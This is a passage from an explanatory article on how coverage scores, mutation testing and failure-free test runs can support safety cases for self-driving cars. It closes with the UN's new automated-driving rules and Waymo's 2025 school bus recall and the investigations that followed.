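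Small errors will accumulate with a large model too, because any vehicle's position depends on all its earlier commands. But the disagreement rates of 34% to 63% don't carry over, because the competition networks strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane in most simulated scenarios, and a commercial system that did so would never be released. A commercial system's remaining failures are likely to be rarer and to involve other road users more often than simple lane keeping.

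Size also changes what some of the measures mean. Many large models divide an image into patches and compute the same neuron's output for each one. Suppose an image has 1,000 patches and the neuron has a 0.1% chance of exceeding its threshold on each. If the patches are independent and one active patch is enough to cover the neuron, a single image has a 63% chance of covering it (1 − 0.999^1000). Five images raise this to over 99%. Neuron coverage would then reach its maximum almost at once, as code coverage does, unless the tester counted patches differently or set a much higher threshold.

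Mutants made before training are slow to produce for small networks and even slower for larger ones, because each mutant requires several full training runs. Changing an already trained network avoids these runs, but in the 86-bug study the resulting mutants were usually less realistic.

Measures based on the vehicle's behaviour depend much less on the size of the network. DriveFuzz only needs to control the scenario and observe the car. Each run took about 150 seconds on average, with 94% of that time spent on simulation. A larger model would still take longer to run, and the simulator would have to produce convincing data for every camera, radar and lidar at once.

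Message-level mutants don't require retraining either, but engineers must be able to interpret the messages. Waymo's model outputs a list of explicit objects, so a tester could in principle delete a pedestrian from the list before the next component receives it. In a system that goes directly from pixels to steering, a tester can delay or distort the camera images and steering commands, but can't delete a pedestrian this way because there is no object list.

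## What test scores can contribute to a safety case

A company that wants to run driverless cars has to persuade a regulator, and usually its own managers, that the cars are safe enough. It normally does this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. The argument starts with a claim about the vehicle, such as "the car will very rarely hit a pedestrian in this city". The developer divides this into smaller claims about perception, planning and braking until each is narrow enough to support with tests or calculations. A coverage or mutation score can support one of the narrowest claims, that the tests of one network were thorough.

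### From a high score to a safe car

Suppose a pedestrian detector passes all its tests, and the tests have a coverage score of 95%. To get from there to a safe car, the developer needs four premises:

1. The tests reach the behaviour that matters on the road.
2. The oracle recognises wrong behaviour.
3. The score responds to real faults.
4. Results for the network carry over to the vehicle.

An assessor who was 80% sure of each of the four premises, and whose doubts were independent, would be only 41% sure that all four were true (0.8⁴). But when a premise fails, the developer can often still make a smaller claim.

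A list of operating conditions, checked against records of what the cars encounter, is the best support for the claim that the tests reach the relevant behaviour. If the cars encounter fog in the city and the tests contain none, the developer can add foggy tests or keep the cars off the road in fog. In that second case, the safety case covers only driving without fog, which may be good enough for a robotaxi service. The developer can't address a gap in neuron coverage by restricting driving, because there is no way to instruct a car to avoid streets that activate a particular neuron.

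To check the oracle, testers can give it outputs they know to be wrong and count how many it flags. DeepTest's rule would miss many of them because its tolerance is wide, and the coverage score would not show this. With a poor oracle, the developer can claim only that the network processed the test images.

To show that a score tracks real faults, researchers would need a collection of driving faults with known causes. They could then check whether higher-scoring test sets of the same size expose more of them. The evidence so far is discouraging for coverage and thin for mutants of driving networks. Even without an established link to real faults, however, a mutation score is more informative than a coverage score. Shin values mutation testing because it makes claims about tests falsifiable, as the tests either distinguish a given mutant or they don't. A developer can still claim that the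 tests would probably detect a later version of the network that broke in the same way as one of the distinguished mutants, whereas neuron coverage only shows which neurons passed a threshold.

A developer can check the last premise by running the same scenarios with the network alone and with the whole vehicle. When Ul Haq and colleagues did this in simulation, passing the component test was very weak evidence of safe driving. Shin describes a failure that needs a remedy outside the network. Glare causes the perception stage to misclassify a pedestrian as a shadow, and the planner, which has a rule to drive through shadows, hits the pedestrian. More training data might make this error rarer, but perception will never be perfect, so Shin argues for passing its uncertainty to the planner. A high coverage score for the perception network is no evidence that the planner handles such uncertainty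 safely.

Counting driving scenes instead of neurons only partly solves this problem. Shin points out that scene and scenario coverage treat the driving system as a black box, so they cannot show whether the tests exercised its internal safeguards. Even if component results don't carry over to the whole car, they still measure how often the detector misses people in images like those tested. The developer can use that rate in a calculation for the whole car, along with the chance that another sensor detects the same person.

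### What a run of passed tests proves

A simpler kind of evidence needs neither coverage nor mutants. If the network fails on a share p of scenes in actual driving, the chance that it passes n independent, randomly drawn scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n      = 0.05
n × ln(1 - p)  = ln(0.05) ≈ -3
p              ≈ 3 / n        because ln(1 - p) ≈ -p for small p
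```

With 3,000 tests and no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.74/3,000, or 0.16%. Both bounds depend on a good oracle and apply only to the software version tested and the kind of driving sampled.

The bound does not apply to tests chosen to raise coverage, because they are not a random sample of driving. For example, with a tolerance of 3 degrees, the toy steering network passes on every image for which x1 + x2 is at most 1.15, and such images can cover all four of its activation patterns. A tester could collect 3,000 of them, reach 100% coverage without a failure, and wrongly conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If a third of real scenes are brighter than this limit, the true rate is about 33%.

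The choice of test scenes can also make a network look worse than it is. Suppose fog makes up 10% of driving, but a careful tester might draw half of 3,000 scenes from fog. If the network fails in 15 scenes, all in fog, its failure rate across the tests is 0.5%. Its failure rate in fog is 15/1,500 = 1%, so its estimated failure rate in actual driving is 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%.

This correction works because the tester knows how common fog is and drew the scenes at random within each condition. It therefore suits projection coverage, whose conditions have names and frequencies, but not a program that alters images until a neuron activates, because nobody knows how often such images would occur on the road.

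### Hundreds of millions of miles

Fatal crashes are so rare that a random sample of driving has to be enormous to say anything about them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how large. In 2013, road traffic in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would need about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles without a death. They assumed 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph:

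| Goal | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, 95% confidence, no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The same with 50% confidence | 64 million | 2.9 years |
| Estimate of the rate to within 20%, 95% confidence | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

The middle row follows from their formula. They included 50% confidence because the car industry sometimes uses it for vehicle components.

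Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the 275-million-mile test, with only a 22% chance of finishing it without a death. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries, and that developers need other methods. The human death rate is a rough benchmark for a robotaxi because it includes motorcycles and every kind of road.

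The mileage itself is less of an obstacle than it was at the time of the RAND report, when Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. According to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take a little over two and a half years.

The harder problem now is that the software changes before it has been driven far enough to show how safe it is. Waymo's school bus recall, described below, covered software from 11 weeks of 2025. At two million miles a week, that is at most 22 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would only show that the fatality rate was below about 14 per 100 million miles, more than 12 times the human rate. Miles driven with earlier versions are also evidence, because much of the software carries over,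 but how much weight to give them is a matter of judgement.

### Standards and the new UN rules

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as a detector that misses a person in a costume. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, focuses on the safety case.

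The United Nations has now taken up the safety case too. On 24 June 2026, its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes two votes on identical requirements. In the first, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part and approved the rules unanimously. That agreement lets a vehicle produced in one country be sold in the others without further checks. In the second, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, adopted the rules under a 1998 agreement that has no such mutual recognition. The UN secretariat expects the rules to take effect in January 2027.

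Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* quotes the draft's principle that a system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". To show this, manufacturers must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and present a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle regulations. They must also have a safety management system and monitor the vehicles after launch. UN News (2026) adds that the management system is subject to independent audit and that test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria. Those criteria would have to address questions such as whether simulated fog affects a network as real fog does.

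The rules deliberately leave much unspecified. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that it sets no single performance figure. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told delegates in March that they depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass marks.

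None of these accounts mentions neuron coverage or mutation testing, though summaries would not normally include that much detail. A manufacturer could presumably offer either score as supporting evidence, but would then have to defend the four premises behind it. A separate guidance document on evidence may provide more detail. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a spring draft that was due for revision by September.

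Because of this openness, two manufacturers can submit such different evidence that a regulator struggles to compare it. A fixed requirement of, say, 90% neuron coverage would be much easier to check, but the experiments on coverage give little reason to expect that it would make cars safer.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until it has finished loading. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped but drove on too early. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and explained the cause in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

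Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to make room. The features had been there for some time before the release without causing this behaviour.

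The filing also gives a view of how Waymo handles a fault in service:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | The first known case occurs, which Waymo finds through field monitoring |
| October | Engineers investigate a rising rate of such events and identify the behaviour |
| 30 October | The company's Field Safety Committee orders a fix outside the normal release schedule |
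| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 2 December | Its Safety Board decides on a recall after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses |

Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions. It also wrote that the fix had been successfully validated, but did not describe the tests. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent on 3 December, NHTSA requested every relevant test and simulation, along with the measures and criteria that Waymo used to assess safety and prediction performance. Waymo's answer would have to include any coverage or mutation score it used for this purpose.

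The technical cause is not public. Waymo left the filing's field for the cause blank, and the description doesn't reveal whether the new prediction method was a neural network, or why tests before the August release missed the problem. One can therefore only guess what each score might have shown beforehand:

| Measure | What it might have shown |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Probably nothing, because tests with stopped buses could activate the same neurons whether or not the car then waited |
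| Surprise adequacy | Probably little, because school buses are a familiar sight to Waymo's cars |
| Coverage of conditions | A missing combination, if engineers had listed "waiting for a school bus" and "blocking a priority vehicle" as conditions |
| Mutants of a prediction network | Whether the tests would notice changed predictions, if a network makes them |
| Mutants of messages between modules | That one wrong prediction about the bus could make the car drive on |

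Altering messages looks the most promising, because the features that made the car drive on were already in the software before August. A tester could have changed the prediction sent to the planner so that the bus appeared to be waiting for the car to move. If the simulated car then drove past the stop arm, engineers would have found the weakness before a new prediction method exposed it on the road. But the test scenarios would have had to include a stopped bus, and someone would have had to think of that alteration.

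An ordinary system test might have been enough to reveal the fault. A simulator can easily check a partial specification such as the rule that a car must stay stopped while the stop arm is out. Running a few hundred scenes with the stop arm out for every release would test the behaviour directly. Waymo may well have done something like this, in which case the question is why those scenes did not trigger the fault.

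The incidents continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause. No score for a neural network would cover the assistant's mistake, but a system test could, by changing the answer from "yes" to "no" and checking what the car does.

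NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* dates the announcement to 9 November and reports Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's aim of identifying what caused the later incidents, so their causes are also still unsettled.

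It is also unclear how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers around school buses. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer expressed confidence that its cars do better. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimates that they do perhaps ten times worse, and asks how outsiders can trust a company's word that a problem is fixed. By January, Waymo's cars had committed at least two dozen violations in Austin, where human drivers had once committed more than 10,000 a year. These totals don't show which does better, because human drivers also encounter far more school buses.

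A fair comparison needs the number of encounters with stopped school buses, which NHTSA asked Waymo to report for each vehicle. It also needs an oracle independent of the company. Cameras on the buses can provide one, as they did in the January incident, whereas a count of citations misses any violation that nobody reported.

With both, the 3/n bound would apply reasonably well, because the encounters come from actual driving and nobody selected them to raise a score. If Waymo's cars met 3,000 stopped school buses a week, one week without a violation would support a violation rate below 0.1%. Supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 100 weeks without a violation, on essentially unchanged software.
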